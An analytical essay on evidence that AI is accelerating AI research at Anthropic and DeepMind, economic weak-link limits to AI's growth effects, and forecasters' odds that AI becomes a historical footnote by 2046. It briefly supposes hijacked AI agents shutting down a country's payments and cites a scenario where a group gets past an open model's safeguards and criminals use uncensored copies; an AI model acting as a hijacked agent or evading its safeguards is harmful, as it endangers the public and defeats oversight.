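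Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, but deciding what to try next is more central to research. Anthropic tested Claude on such decisions at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. That is quick progress, although choices at difficult points may not be typical of the rest of the work.

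In a public report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by a large amount, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the report, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

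METR's staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, the rate without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one (1 + 0.2 × 0.9), so AI sped up progress by a factor of roughly 1.6.

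Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

These estimates are quite fragile. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduces the figure to 1.4, possibly because the index had scored Anthropic's older models too low, which would make Anthropic's recent progress look faster than it was. The scores also mostly reflect well-defined tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said it removed the evidence to avoid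 helping other developers.

The result still surprised some well-informed people. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. Mowshowitz also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such a short trend is weak support for a forecast of full automation, since the last parts of a job are often the hardest to automate.

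Google DeepMind saw much less effect on its own research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI had automated some parts of the work but people remained involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

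On 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) lists ways AI now helps, such as tuning settings, generating training data and finding errors. But Kavukcuoglu didn't claim that the process runs on its own, and he said people would keep overseeing it.

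His remarks and the October findings could both be right, because AI could help a company finish more versions of a model without making the best one improve faster. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, each with a different balance between speed and depth. The October report should still count for more, because it was a formal assessment and his remarks were a judgement.

AI could write most of the code and still speed up research only a little. Suppose a research team spends 40 per cent of its time programming and the rest choosing experiments, waiting for results and working out what they mean. If AI did all the programming instantly, the team would finish a project in 60 per cent of the old time, or 1.67 times as fast. If guiding the AI took up half of the time saved, the project would take 80 per cent of the old time and the team would be only 1.25 times as fast.

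AI probably sped up AI research at Anthropic in 2026, but it is unclear by how much and whether the same is true elsewhere. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes the most extreme case, Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, in which compute is the only remaining limit on the pace of progress. Better AI might design more efficient chips, but someone would still have to build the factories, connect the power and get local residents to agree.

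### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

Economists have an older reason to doubt that rapid progress in some kinds of work can transform the whole economy. In the 1960s William Baumol and William Bowen studied the finances of the performing arts. A Beethoven quartet takes four musicians as long to play now as it did in Beethoven's time, but musicians' pay has risen many times over, because otherwise they would have left for industries where productivity and wages were growing. Concerts therefore became more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. As some things get cheaper, a growing share of spending goes to things that still take as much work to produce.

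In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies a similar idea to AI, comparing production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers can do certain calculations very quickly, but people still have to decide which calculations are worth doing. In the journal version, *AI and Our Economic Future*, he points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive.

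#### How large the gain could be

The limit is easy to calculate if an economy needs its tasks in fixed proportions. Suppose a law firm has ten lawyers, and every case needs equal time for research and in court. Five lawyers do the research and five go to court. If AI does the research at almost no cost, all ten can go to court, and the firm can handle twice as many cases. It can't handle more than that, however fast the AI gets, because each case still needs a lawyer in court.

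In general, let s be the share of all work that AI takes over at negligible cost. The workers who did that work join those doing the remaining share, 1 − s. The remaining tasks then have 1/(1 − s) times as many workers as before, so output can rise at most by a factor of:

1/(1 − s)

The table converts this into annual growth, assuming the change happens evenly over twenty years. The cut-offs for the footnote outcome are 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points a year.

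| Share of work automated (s) | Output rises at most by a factor of | Added growth (% a year) | Compared with the cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 0.1 | Below both |
| 6% | 1.06 | 0.3 | About the lower one |
| 11% | 1.12 | 0.6 | About the upper one |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.1 | Nearly twice the upper one |
| 50% | 2 | 3.5 | About six times the upper one |
| 90% | 10 | 12.2 | About twenty times the upper one |

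For example, 20 per cent gives a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25, which is equivalent to economic growth of 1.12 per cent a year for twenty years.

An impressive technology can therefore have a small effect if it applies to little of the economy's work. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP, so on this reasoning even an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2 per cent richer. If AI saved every worker the 2 per cent of working time it now saves its users, and never saved more, it would add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth.

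But the bottleneck has to be very tight to keep AI's effect that small. If AI took over a fifth of all work by 2046, leaving people to do the rest, it would still have added more to annual growth than IT did on average from 1974 to 2012. Each further step in automation also raises output more as fewer tasks remain. Going from 80 to 90 per cent automation doubles output, from five times the original level to ten.

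#### What the formula leaves out

Some of the assumptions make the limit too high. AI costs money to run, and factories, land and raw materials can also be scarce. Workers may also not move to useful tasks. If AI automates 20 per cent of work but half of the time it frees goes into unnecessary meetings, output rises by only 12.5 per cent. This adds just under 0.6 percentage points to annual growth instead of 1.1.

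Fixed proportions make the limit too strict, because people can often replace one task with another. A company with unlimited free analysis might need fewer meetings, and a patient with a good AI adviser might need fewer appointments. Economists measure how easily tasks can replace each other with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 when the proportions are fixed, and the weak-link argument applies whenever it is below 1. In a standard model where labour is the only scarce input, the limit becomes:

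(1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 2. Automating 20 per cent of work could then multiply output by 1.56 instead of 1.25, and automating half of it could multiply output by 4 instead of 2. The strength of the weak-link argument therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody knows well for tasks AI hasn't yet taken over.

The effect on annual growth also depends on how quickly workers change jobs. In 1900 about 40 per cent of American workers farmed, compared with under 2 per cent now. The move from farming to other jobs could have raised the output of everything else by a factor of about 1.6. Spread over 125 years, that is only 0.4 per cent a year, but over twenty years it would have been 2.5 per cent a year.

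### Forecasts based on weak links

Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti have used American data to estimate how automation affected past growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their talk, reports that automation accounted for about half of that growth. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) estimates that machines' productivity at individual tasks grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, and that most of automation's benefit came from handing tasks to machines that then kept improving quickly. These estimates are preliminary. An earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), put the gap at 5 points or more, though on a slightly different measure.

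This history partly supports both sides. Automation has been important for growth since the Industrial Revolution, so AI could be important too. But American growth has stayed at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through electricity, cars and computers. New technologies may have mostly kept growth going as the gains from older ones ran out. AI could do the same and still avoid the footnote outcome, because the yardstick measures AI's contribution to growth and doesn't require growth to speed up.

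Jones and Tonetti, both leading growth economists, have published forecasts that vary widely. In one, cited by Coey (2026) in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, output is 4 per cent higher by 2040, and explosive growth might become visible only some time after 2100. Starting from 2026, 4 per cent is just under 0.3 points a year, so this path starts out below the lower cut-off. In their fastest scenario, every task improves as quickly as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040.

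Some critics think even the fastest scenario is too slow. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, expecting automation to come much earlier. The disagreement is partly about which tasks AI will take over next. A key assumption in a January talk by Jones and Tonetti (*Past Automation and Future AI*, 2026) is that newly automated tasks are, on average, those with the highest labour costs. As a task becomes the bottleneck, the people who do it can charge more, which gives developers a stronger reason to automate it.

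The incentive to remove a bottleneck doesn't guarantee success. Airlines would have paid a great deal for a quiet, efficient supersonic plane, but engineers still haven't built one. Jones thinks growth could accelerate, but only after AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links, which would delay the largest gains.

Weak links may also make AI's harms arrive sooner than its benefits, because improving a chain requires strengthening every weak link, while breaking one is enough to damage it. Jones gives the example of someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such an attack could make AI historically important even if it had added little to productivity.

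### How tight a bottleneck would have to be

The claim is wrong in its strongest form. If any one of courts, construction or human judgement stayed slow, AI might only double output instead of increasing it tenfold, however good it became at everything else. Better models don't automatically remove such limits, and having several ways to improve the models doesn't help much if the limit is outside them.

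The modest version is much less vulnerable to this kind of bottleneck. If AI could affect roughly 40 per cent of work, in line with the Penn Wharton estimate for GDP, it would have to take over a little more than a quarter of that share by 2046 to add 0.6 points a year. Lawyers could still argue every case in court, nurses care for every patient, and builders lay every brick. A bottleneck in those jobs would limit AI's effect but leave it well above negligible.

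To keep AI below the lower cut-off, a bottleneck would have to hold automation to less than about 6 per cent of all work for twenty years. A shortage of human judgement in a few professions couldn't do that. A lasting loss of chips might, and so might a ban across most of the world economy or a failure to make AI reliable enough to work without constant checking. Each would affect nearly all of AI's uses at once, so having many uses would offer little protection.

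## How likely a footnote outcome is

No single setback is likely to hold AI to less than 6 per cent of all work for twenty years. For AI to end up as a footnote by 2046, three conditions would probably have to hold together:

1. AI makes no large further gain in capability.
2. People make little use of today's tools, or governments or companies withdraw them.
3. AI doesn't recover in time to make a difference by 2046.

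"Capability" here means what customers can use. A lasting ban on new models would therefore meet the first condition, even if laboratories had better ones. So would a lasting failure to make agents secure enough for sensitive work.

### Multiplying the probabilities

The chance that all three conditions hold is:

P(footnote) = P(stall) × P(little use | stall) × P(no recovery | stall and little use)

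The vertical bar means "given". The second term is the chance that people make little use of AI in a world where it has already stalled, which is higher than the overall chance that they make little use of it. The figures below are only illustrations, one set for a sceptic and one for a believer in AI. The last column shows what happens if the believer accepts the sceptic's figure in that row and changes nothing else.

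| Condition | Sceptic | Believer | Believer's result with the sceptic's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large further gain in capability | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.5% |
| Little use of today's tools, given a stall | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.5% |
| No recovery by 2046, given both | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.1% |
| All three | 14.7% | 1.5% | – |

Even the sceptic, who thinks a stall is much more likely than not, gets only about 15 per cent.

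The second row matters most because the two differ there by the largest factor. The evidence on it is mixed. A growing number of Americans use AI almost every day, but it still saves most workers little time, and companies can easily cancel their subscriptions.

The sceptic's 0.7 in the first row is hard to defend. Models were still improving quickly in late 2026, so a stall would probably have to come from a shortage of chips, power or money, or from a ban.

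For the third row, suppose important new methods arrive at random, with an 80 per cent chance of at least one in 20 years. The chance of at least one within 12 years, early enough for firms to put it to use by 2046, is then about 62 per cent, which leaves a 38 per cent chance of none. The true chance of none would be higher, because research funding would fall if few people paid for AI over a long period. Both 0.5 and 0.7 are therefore plausible.

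Someone who can't decide between the sceptic and the believer should average their two answers, which gives about 8 per cent. Averaging their inputs first and then multiplying gives only 6 per cent (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6), which is too low because people who are pessimistic about one input tend to be pessimistic about the others.

### How the causes affect each other

One event can bring about several of these conditions at once. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that hijacked AI agents shut down a large country's payments for weeks. Investors and governments would both react, perhaps like this:

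| | If the disaster happens | If it doesn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting investment crash | 70% | 20% | 25% |
| Ban across most of the world economy | 30% | 2% | 4.8% |
| Both | 21% | 0.4% | 2.5% |

Multiplying the overall chances of a crash and a ban gives a 1.2 per cent chance of both. The correct figure in this example is about twice that, because most cases with both follow the disaster. Less dramatic events can also make setbacks more likely to occur together. For example, a disappointing new model could frighten investors, who would then stop funding the research that might have fixed its faults.

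The believer could make a similar mistake with the second row of the calculation. If the chance of little use is 10 per cent after a stall but 1 per cent if AI keeps improving, it is 3.7 per cent overall. Using 3.7 per cent instead of 10 would reduce the believer's answer from 1.5 to 0.6 per cent.

Other causes make each other less likely. Governments are most likely to ban AI if it frightens them, and a technology that has stopped improving is less frightening. For example, a stall would weaken Amodei's case for slowing down, because that case depends on AI speeding up its own development.

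Attacks that use AI can also increase demand for it, even if they lead to restrictions on some models. In one of the imagined scenarios in CFG's *The future of AI*, a research collective gets past the safeguards of a powerful open model by December 2027. Uncensored versions soon spread online, and criminals use them against shops, logistics firms and town governments. Crowds protest against the whole industry, and the United States, the European Union and China ban the publication of large models. But by mid-2028 small companies are paying for closed AI models to defend themselves.

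A disaster bad enough to cause a worldwide ban would also be hard for historians to ignore.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey on several of the causes, including losses from cybercrime and when a major government will restrict the release of a model. Separate forecasts can't show how the causes combine, so estimating the chance of a footnote outcome also requires conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a ban if there is a disaster. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists conditional questions among those on which nobody yet knows how well AI forecasters perform.

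### Whether a new AI winter could end before 2046

Past AI winters lasted long enough to make the third condition believable. The table shows when winters of the same lengths would end if they began in 2028.

| Precedent | Length | End of a similar winter |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's funding for AI after 1974 | 9 years | 2037 |
| British funding for AI after 1973 | Almost 10 years | About 2038 |
| American funding for machine translation after 1966 | 20 years | 2048 |
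| Funding and interest after expert systems | 6 to more than 20 years | 2034 to after 2048 |

The winter would have to end by about 2038 to leave firms enough time before 2046. Going by the four precedents, it would end just in time in two cases and too late in one, while the fourth depends on which history one accepts. This roughly matches the believer's 0.5, but four cases are far too few to rule out the sceptic's 0.7.

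An AI winter that began soon would have time to end before 2046, but a later one would leave less time to recover. A nine-year winter that began in 2038 would last until 2047. By 2038, though, people would have had more than a decade to build AI into their work, and the models would probably have improved a good deal.

CFG also imagines a much shorter "bright winter". In this scenario, a leading company bets on a training run with five times the compute of any public model, and in mid-2027 the result is only slightly better than before. AI shares collapse and many start-ups close. But coding assistants, research tools and digital companions each keep tens of millions of users, and investors cautiously return during 2028. The scenario meets the first condition but not the second, because people keep using the tools they have.

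CFG chose its scenarios partly to provoke thought and gave them no probabilities, though it considers a future without much disruption unlikely. Some of the scenario's details already differ from what has happened. It has progress largely levelling off by late 2026 after investors lose interest in large projects, but both progress and investment were still growing fast.

### What forecasters expect

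Two public forecasting sites have asked about the five futures that Aaronson and Barak described, including AI-Fizzle, in which AI disappoints much as nuclear power did. Metaculus will settle its question, *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), in 2050. In November 2025 its 245 forecasters gave 30.6 per cent to Futurama, 24.4 per cent to AI-Dystopia and 19 per cent to Singularia. The other 26 per cent went to AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse. Neither was in the top three, so AI-Fizzle must have had between 7 and 19 per cent.

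In December 2025, the price on Manifold's play-money market *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* implied a 10 per cent chance of AI-Fizzle. The site's moderators will decide the result in 2150, so traders have almost no reason to correct a wrong price. Someone certain that AI won't fizzle could bet 90 to win back 100, a return of less than 0.1 per cent a year. Traders also disagree about what counts as AI-Fizzle. One asked whether it would include a world war that stopped people from trying to build more powerful AI.

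*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the views of a more carefully chosen group. The panel, known as LEAP, surveys 339 experts, 60 "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public. The institute asked them what they expected AI's net impact on society to be by the end of 2040. They answered on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, which works roughly like the scale for earthquakes, so each level is far larger than the one below. Level 6 is a "technology of the year", such as the video recorder. Level 7 includes credit cards and social media, and level 8 includes electricity and cars. Levels 9 and 10 are for changes like the Industrial Revolution and the rise of humans.

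The institute repeated the question in April and May 2026 and published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Forecast | Date | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | November 2025 | AI-Fizzle, judged in 2050 | 7–19% |
| Manifold | December 2025 | AI-Fizzle, judged in 2150 | 10% |
| LEAP experts | Summer 2025 | Level 6 or below by 2040 | 16% |
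| LEAP experts | Summer 2025 | Level 7 or below by 2040 | 37% |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Level 7 or below by 2040 | 30% |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Level 7 or below by 2040 | 34.5% |
| LEAP public | Summer 2025 | Level 7 or below by 2040 | 57% |

A footnote outcome covers level 6 and below and part of level 7, so it doesn't exactly match any of these outcomes. Historians would give AI a minor place if it mattered only as much as credit cards, but they might not if it mattered as much as social media. The computer probably belongs higher, at level 8 with electricity. If the experts' figure for level 6 and below fell in proportion between the two surveys, they now put the chance of a footnote outcome between 13 and 30 per cent.

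The experts' figure is about as high as the sceptic's, which is 15 per cent or higher, and this is a reason to be wary of the believer's 1.5 per cent. But several things probably push the experts' figure up. The question concerns 2040, so it counts some futures in which AI becomes important only between 2040 and 2046. People who have to divide 100 per cent among six levels also tend to give some to each. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* explains that nobody will score this question because the answer is subjective, and the institute offered prizes for thoughtful explanations, not for accuracy.

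Self-selection probably biases the forecasts in the other direction, because people who volunteer to forecast AI tend to find it important. The institute listed about 4,000 experts, and fewer than one in ten took part. It then gave more weight to the kinds of expert who had been less likely to reply. This hardly changed the results, but it can't correct for unmeasured differences in enthusiasm. The public, with less reason to be interested in AI, expected a much smaller impact.

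But superforecasters, who earned their reputations mostly on geopolitical questions, came close to agreeing with the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no systematic difference between the forecasts of economists and those of people in the AI industry. So a financial interest in AI doesn't seem to explain much of the experts' optimism.

Some specialists hardly consider a footnote outcome. In their 2025 podcast extending current trends, Epoch AI's Sevilla and Edelman discussed economic growth of 10 per cent a year by 2035. They expected people to adopt new abilities quickly and thought infrastructure and training were more likely to cause a slowdown. One of them said that by 2040 "my forecasting fails", because the trends lead to such extreme results. *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) called it nearly certain that AI would have large effects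 within five to ten years. It also predicted that the rapid gains from reasoning models would soon end, which turned out to be too cautious.

### How accurate recent forecasts have been

In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared forecasts from roughly the previous 18 months with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18.

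| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Tasks of three hours at 80% reliability | End of 2026 (most forecasters) | April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
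| Share of work done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None yet (most forecasters) | None yet |

Todd included his own mistakes, such as giving only a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve a famous mathematical problem by the end of 2027. He may also have been too optimistic about revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026.

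His comparison is good evidence that forecasters underestimated what AI could do, but they were right about GDP and employment. Whether AI becomes a footnote depends on its effect on the world, so the forecasters' record gives less reason to dismiss the experts who expect that effect to be small.

The mistakes are also less independent than they look. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. It did last, and many of the forecasts were wrong for that reason, so they are closer to one mistake than to several. Forecasters who have now adjusted to the faster trend could be too optimistic if it slows.

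### Why eighteen months says little about twenty years

Small errors in a forecast growth rate compound over time. Suppose one forecaster expects the use of AI to grow by 20 per cent a year and another expects 30 per cent. After 18 months their forecasts differ by only 13 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from survey error. After 20 years the higher forecast is five times the lower.

A short record is even less helpful for rare events. Suppose one person thinks the chance of an AI disaster that leads to a worldwide ban is 1 per cent a year, and another thinks it is 3 per cent. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one such disaster is 18 per cent on the first estimate and 46 per cent on the second. But 18 months without one would surprise neither of them, because the chance of that is 98.5 per cent on the first estimate and 95.5 per cent on the second.

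Researchers don't yet know whether people who forecast well on short-term questions also do well on longer-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions from 2022 that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute says it will need results from 2030 to compare short-term accuracy with accuracy over five to eight years, which is less than half of the time to 2046.

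Long-range forecasts about AI can also change suddenly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a large survey of experts, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. Better methods might not have helped much. Aaronson wrote in *On being wrong about AI* that even with hindsight he knew of no principle that should have led him to predict the AI boom.

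In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who was about to join Anthropic, concluded that people should have wide error bars about AI's future. He wouldn't have been surprised if language models outdid human experts at most mental work within three to five years, or if they became much cheaper and only somewhat better. He thought something in between was more likely than either.

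Carlini's case for rapid progress was that nobody could point to a law of nature that limits language models. Physics explains why a hot-air balloon can't reach the Moon, but critics of language models had only predicted limits, which the models kept exceeding. Carlini had predicted some of those limits himself, and until about 2021 he thought of language models as toys.

Carlini gave two reasons why AI might plateau. People who scale up a technology many times over tend to meet problems nobody foresaw, and the money can run out. NASA's share of American government spending grew about fortyfold in its first seven years, then halved within five years and never recovered. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. Carlini thought a recession, a disappointing model or public irritation with constant hype could end the funding for AI. The comparison with NASA is weaker now that AI companies have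 large revenues, since Moon landings never earned any. If AI was heading for a plateau, he expected scaling problems and diminishing returns within a few years, and he thought funding might run out within a year or two. It had not run out twenty months later, when investors paid a record sum for Anthropic's shares.

But uncertainty about how capable AI will become doesn't make a footnote outcome likely. Even in Carlini's plateau scenario, companies build language models into more products, and the result is "a Big Deal". He compared that future with the internet bubble of 1998 to 2000, when people expected too much too soon from a technology that later became very important. AI would have to do much worse than this, the more pessimistic of his two futures, to become a footnote.
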